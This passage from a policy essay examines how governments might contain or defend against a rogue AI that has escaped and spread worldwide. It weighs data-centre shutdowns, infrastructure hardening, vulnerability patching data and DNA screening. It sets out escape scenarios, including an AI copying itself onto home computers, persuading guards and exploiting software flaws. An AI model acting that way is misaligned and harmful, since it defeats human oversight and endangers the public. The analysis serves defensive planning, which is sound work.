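Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread around the world. He argues that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because measures that one country takes alone and in a hurry are dangerous and probably inadequate. Since good remedies seem to be lacking, he considers prevention all the more important. "We have only bad options left to us," he told Vox. He thinks an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction is unlikely, but that a loss of control is likely enough to prepare for.

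Vermeer's first conclusion partly follows from the measures he chose. A measure that one country can take alone, quickly and everywhere will almost certainly be blunt, because it has to work on machines that the country doesn't control and can't find. Vermeer makes a good case against three such measures. He doesn't show that governments working together would fail, and he says that coordination in advance could make other options possible.

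The table shows how far an international agreement would help with each measure. The last row lists the obvious step for cooperating governments, which Vermeer excluded because it is a collection of local measures.

| Measure | What an agreement could solve | What would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| HEMP | Retaliation by other nuclear powers | Shielded machines and enormous harm to people |
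| Internet shutdown | Control of networks, root servers and exchange points abroad | Private links, and copies that keep running offline |
| Programs that fight the AI | Permission to enter computers abroad | Keeping control of the programs and finding every copy |
| Switching off data centres everywhere | Access to sites abroad | Home computers and hidden chips |

Switching off the world's AI data centres would badly weaken a rogue AI because, as Barnett notes, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. If data centres held ten million AI chips and governments switched off 99 percent of them, the remaining 100,000 could still run 12,500 copies of a trillion-parameter model at eight chips each, so the AI might well survive. But it would have lost nearly all its computing power, while people kept the internet, the power grid and most ordinary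 computers. This is a much better trade-off than any of Vermeer's three options.

A small model running on home computers would be harder to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward when an AI is confined to data centres and much harder when it has spread to personal computers. The paper suggests putting hidden marks in AI-written text to help trace rogue systems, and running publicity campaigns to discourage people from helping them, but concedes that tracking down the systems could be effectively impossible.

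Governments are not ready to act together in this way. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to a single data centre. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, the participants learned only after a week that AI agents were behind an attack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues report that the participants then thought they needed to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They also wanted to shut down selected systems instead of everything, but did not know which were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They thought it was worth isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised, whoever the attackers were.

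Trust would be another obstacle. A country that switched off its data centres would want proof that its rivals had done the same. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, inspectors could confirm that a rival's chips had no power, which is far easier than finding out what running chips are doing. But nobody knows how to verify that a country has deleted every copy of a model. A government that had captured a copy of a very powerful AI might secretly keep it, and other governments would have reason to suspect this even if it had deleted the copy.

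Cooperation would therefore considerably improve the chances of stopping an AI that depends on data centres, but it would help much less against one that can do serious harm from home computers. It would also have to be in place beforehand, because diplomats could not negotiate a worldwide shutdown in the time a large model needs to copy itself, and the AI might be monitoring the networks they used.

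Vermeer also left out attempts to influence the AI, which he thinks are probably an important part of any overall strategy. The participants in RAND's exercise wanted to understand the AI's motives and find a way to communicate with it, but the AI in the scenario did not reply. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), threats probably would not work on such an AI. The paper recommends studying rogue AI on a machine with no network connection, and preparing special teams and equipment in advance. Negotiation might still gain time, but an AI that had already spread around the world would have little reason to give anything up.

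Gruetzemacher thinks a credible threat of drastic containment could discourage an AI from attempting a takeover. The threat would be credible only if people could survive carrying it out. He therefore wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and electricity for a long shutdown, which would also make leaders more willing to order one. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a disaster that destroys essential infrastructure, but Gruetzemacher says no government has acted on their findings.

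## Hardening the systems an escaped AI would attack

Stocks of food and medicine would help people get through a long shutdown. People can also prepare by making an AI's attacks less likely to succeed, which security engineers call hardening. They repair flaws in software, take dangerous equipment off the internet and require several people to approve risky actions.

The best argument that an AI would be easier to defend against than a nuclear strike rests on hardening. Nobody can make a city withstand a warhead, so missile defence has to stop every warhead before it arrives. An AI has no explosive power of its own and has to hurt people through software, laboratories, machines or other people, which defenders can secure in advance. A partial defence is also more useful against an AI. Three warheads getting through out of a hundred could destroy three cities, whereas the harm from an AI breaking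 into three computers out of a hundred depends on what those computers control, and the 97 failed attempts may reveal the AI.

Defenders can also harden a system without knowing who will attack it. Repairing a flaw stops spies, terrorists and a rogue AI alike from exploiting it, so defenders don't have to agree on who is to blame, a question that divided the participants in RAND's exercise.

### Limits that even a superintelligence would face

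Vermeer was pessimistic about fighting an AI that had already spread, but he is more hopeful about keeping one out. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, he and Heitzenrater argue that people could build reliable safeguards against a superintelligence, because even it has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Their essay summarises a RAND paper about protecting American infrastructure. They present this as a hypothesis and don't claim that any defence would be perfect.

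In the paper's main example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add layers of protection. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that no radio signals leak out, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once.

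A message encrypted with a one-time pad can't be deciphered without the key, however clever the attacker. If the message has six letters, one possible key turns it into "attack" and another turns it into "defend", and nothing in the intercepted text shows which is right. Ordinary encryption gives a weaker guarantee, because it depends on the AI finding no mathematical shortcut. Without one, the AI would have to search through the roughly 10^77 possible values of a 256-bit key. Ten million chips that each tried a trillion keys a second would need around 10^58 seconds to try them all, vastly longer than the age of the universe.

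An AI would probably try to get the key from Alice or Bob instead. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and every attempt risks exposure, so a site can require several people to act together. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading any one guard and needs to persuade three. If the chances are independent, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If it tried a thousand such sites, it would have about a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one, but it would probably fail at hundreds first, and somebody would very likely raise the alarm. The calculation understates the risk if one trick, such as a faked order from their boss, works on all three guards.

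But most of these safeguards have already failed against people. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. Shielding a room doesn't stop an employee from carrying a drive out of it. Thieves rarely break encryption, because they can steal the key or trick whoever holds it. These failures make it hard to accept the RAND paper's suggestion that many existing safeguards might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI.

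Alice and Bob also have only one message to protect, while a country has to protect power stations, waterworks, weapons, food supplies and millions of cars that receive software over the air. Engineers would have to keep rechecking all of these as AI improved. Securing them could take years, and people may not have that long. A superintelligence might also attack in a way that nobody had thought to guard against, just as nobody in 1930 was guarding against an atomic bomb.

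The RAND argument is strongest for a few things that a government or company can afford to guard very heavily, such as launch codes and model weights. For everything else, protection depends on how quickly ordinary organisations fix routine security flaws.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed in 2026

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 publicly recorded flaws between January and 14 November 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck's count had passed 100,000 by 13 November. VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

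Attackers have used about 1.4 percent of the flaws, a share that has stayed roughly constant. The share is similar for flaws that AI helped to find. VulnCheck (2026) identified 1,061 of these in the first half of the year, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. A VulnCheck researcher said in July that, for now, AI helps people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

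That 1.4 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because it measures what attackers chose to do. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a 2025 meeting where participants pointed out that criminals made plenty of money without AI. They had little reason to replace methods that worked. An AI that could write an attack for any published flaw in minutes might exploit many flaws that criminals ignore.

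Developers are not fixing software flaws as fast as they are found, at least in open-source software, where the code is public and often maintained by a few volunteers. The best-documented case is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos models. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the models' findings in open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked as fixed out of 37,966 findings. Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) lists 629 flaws as patched.

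| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | 11,813 |
| Marked as fixed in the public ledger | 202 | 217 | 15 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 629 | 208 |

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, has been sceptical of Glasswing from the start. It had already noticed the mismatch between the dashboard and the ledger in September, when Garrity (2026) suggested in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that nobody was checking the ledger properly. But even on Anthropic's figures, its models produced about 57 new findings for every patch during those two months.

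Most of the 37,966 findings are only candidate flaws, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers. At the autumn's rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remain unpatched. Some of the reports don't need a patch. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess.

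Human work is the bottleneck in repairing flaws. Anthropic says its slowest step is having outside experts review each finding, and the maintainers then have to write, test and release a repair. Companies that own their code have done much better. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, 2026). Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger omits repairs partners make to their own products, so VulnCheck's count understates what the project has achieved.

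### Who gains when somebody finds a flaw

The same description that tells a programmer what to repair tells an attacker where to strike. Even a patch without an explanation gives the flaw away, because an attacker can compare the old version of the program with the new one. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI for this than to look for unknown flaws, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. (It uses a much narrower count than VulnCheck, which lists 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026.)

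Attackers can exploit published flaws quickly, as happened with OpenEMR, a free medical-records program used by about 100,000 medical providers who treat more than 200 million patients. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in the program on 8 November 2026 and set up decoy copies in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the first attacks arrived the next day and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days. A researcher who publishes a flaw therefore helps defenders only if they can install the repair before somebody uses the information.

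Suppose owners update half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, or every three days if they hurry. The table shows how many machines are still open to attack when the first attack comes. The 120 and 80 days are VulnCheck's median times from a flaw's publication to its exploitation, counting only flaws that attackers exploited.

| First attack after publication | Still vulnerable, halving every 30 days | Still vulnerable, halving every 3 days |
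|---|---|---|
| 120 days (median in 2025) | 6% | Almost none |
| 80 days (median in early 2026) | 16% | Almost none |
| 1 day (OpenEMR) | 98% | 79% |

Faster patching almost eliminates the danger from slow attackers but does little against one that strikes within a day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now gives federal agencies three days to repair the most dangerous flaws. One of the four tests for identifying those flaws is whether they appear in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. By early December, that catalogue contained none of the eight OpenEMR flaws that VulnCheck had seen attackers use.

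Defenders have one advantage in that they can search their code before they release it. A flaw they remove then never needs a patch, and no attacker learns about it. How much this helps depends on how many flaws there are. If a program has ten and its developers remove nine, an attacker may never find the last one, but removing nine out of ten thousand hardly matters. The Glasswing ledger offers weak evidence about the number of flaws, since it marks about 1,650 findings as duplicates. If searchers keep finding the same flaws, the supply may be limited, and each repair then removes one that an attacker would probably have found. VulnCheck instead treats the duplicates as a sign of delay, because other people had time to find the same flaws.

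Developers can also remove features that hardly anyone needs, along with whatever flaws are in them. Anthropic had Claude look for opportunities to do this in 25 open-source projects, and it flagged 493 issues. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works", according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*.

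Better software would leave people as the easier target. The experts at the 2025 meeting expected AI to help defenders close holes in code while making impersonation and fraud more convincing. They also thought defenders were limited more by their organisations than by technology. Staff have too many alerts to read, new tools are expensive to integrate, and a company pays the whole cost of better security while much of the benefit goes to others. The meeting preceded the surge of 2026, but the slow repairs since then are consistent with this view.

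### Power, water and DNA

An escaped AI could do physical harm by attacking the computers that control power and water systems. Some of these are very poorly protected. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station near Pittsburgh. Controllers of that make came with the password 1111. The operators switched to manual control and the water kept flowing.

Engineers can protect such equipment in ways that software can't undo. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever commands a computer sends. A data diode, a link built to carry signals in only one direction, lets a control room send readings out without letting commands in. These devices fit Vermeer and Heitzenrater's idea of relying on physical limits, although an attacker could still bribe or deceive a person into tampering with them.

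Being able to operate equipment by hand limits the damage when protection fails. In December 2015, hackers cut off about 225,000 electricity customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. A utility can do this only if it still has enough people who know how, and an attack on a whole country at once would leave very few of them for each substation.

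An AI trying to make a biological weapon would probably need a company to produce the DNA. Many of these companies check orders against the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Screening is a useful obstacle, but a customer rejected by one company can try another that doesn't screen, or look for a laboratory with its own DNA-making machine.

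### Preparing to ride out the race

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller have also proposed resilience as a national strategy, which they call "AGI Rideout". The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new weapons that rivals develop with AI. It would not try to win or slow the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The goal is to avoid disaster however AI develops, and to keep as many options open as possible.

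The strategy draws on what made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The closest parallel is probably second-strike capability, which made a surprise attack less worthwhile. Similarly, if the United States could withstand whatever a rival did with AGI, the rival would gain less by getting it first, and both countries would have less reason to sabotage each other's projects.

This plan is more cautious than MAIM because it doesn't require anyone to threaten an attack. But Frelinger and Mueller wrote it with rival states in mind, and part of it could backfire against a rogue AI. A data centre that can survive sabotage by a foreign government could also survive an attempt to cut its power, so its owner would need a reliable way to shut it down from inside. The strategy also leaves developers free to race, so it does little to make a loss of control less likely.

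In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a broader case for resilience in a world where AI accidents are normal. Jackson proposes measures for individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and governments, and argues that even a small advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive advantage. Governments may find this selfish reason to prepare more persuasive than a warning about superintelligence.

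### Buying time

Patching a flaw keeps an escaped AI out of new machines but doesn't remove it from machines it has already entered. It can wait there, look for other flaws or try to deceive the staff. Defenders have to keep hardening their systems for as long as any copy survives, since new software brings new flaws.

But slowing the spread can turn a failing clean-up into a successful one. In the earlier example, 100 copies double every seven days. If people remove them at a rate of 0.05 per day, about 8,240 remain after 90 days. If hardening halves the rate at which the AI makes new copies, the same removal effort holds the number at about 100, and faster removal makes it fall. If nobody removes any copies, the population still reaches 742,000, but in 180 days instead of 90.
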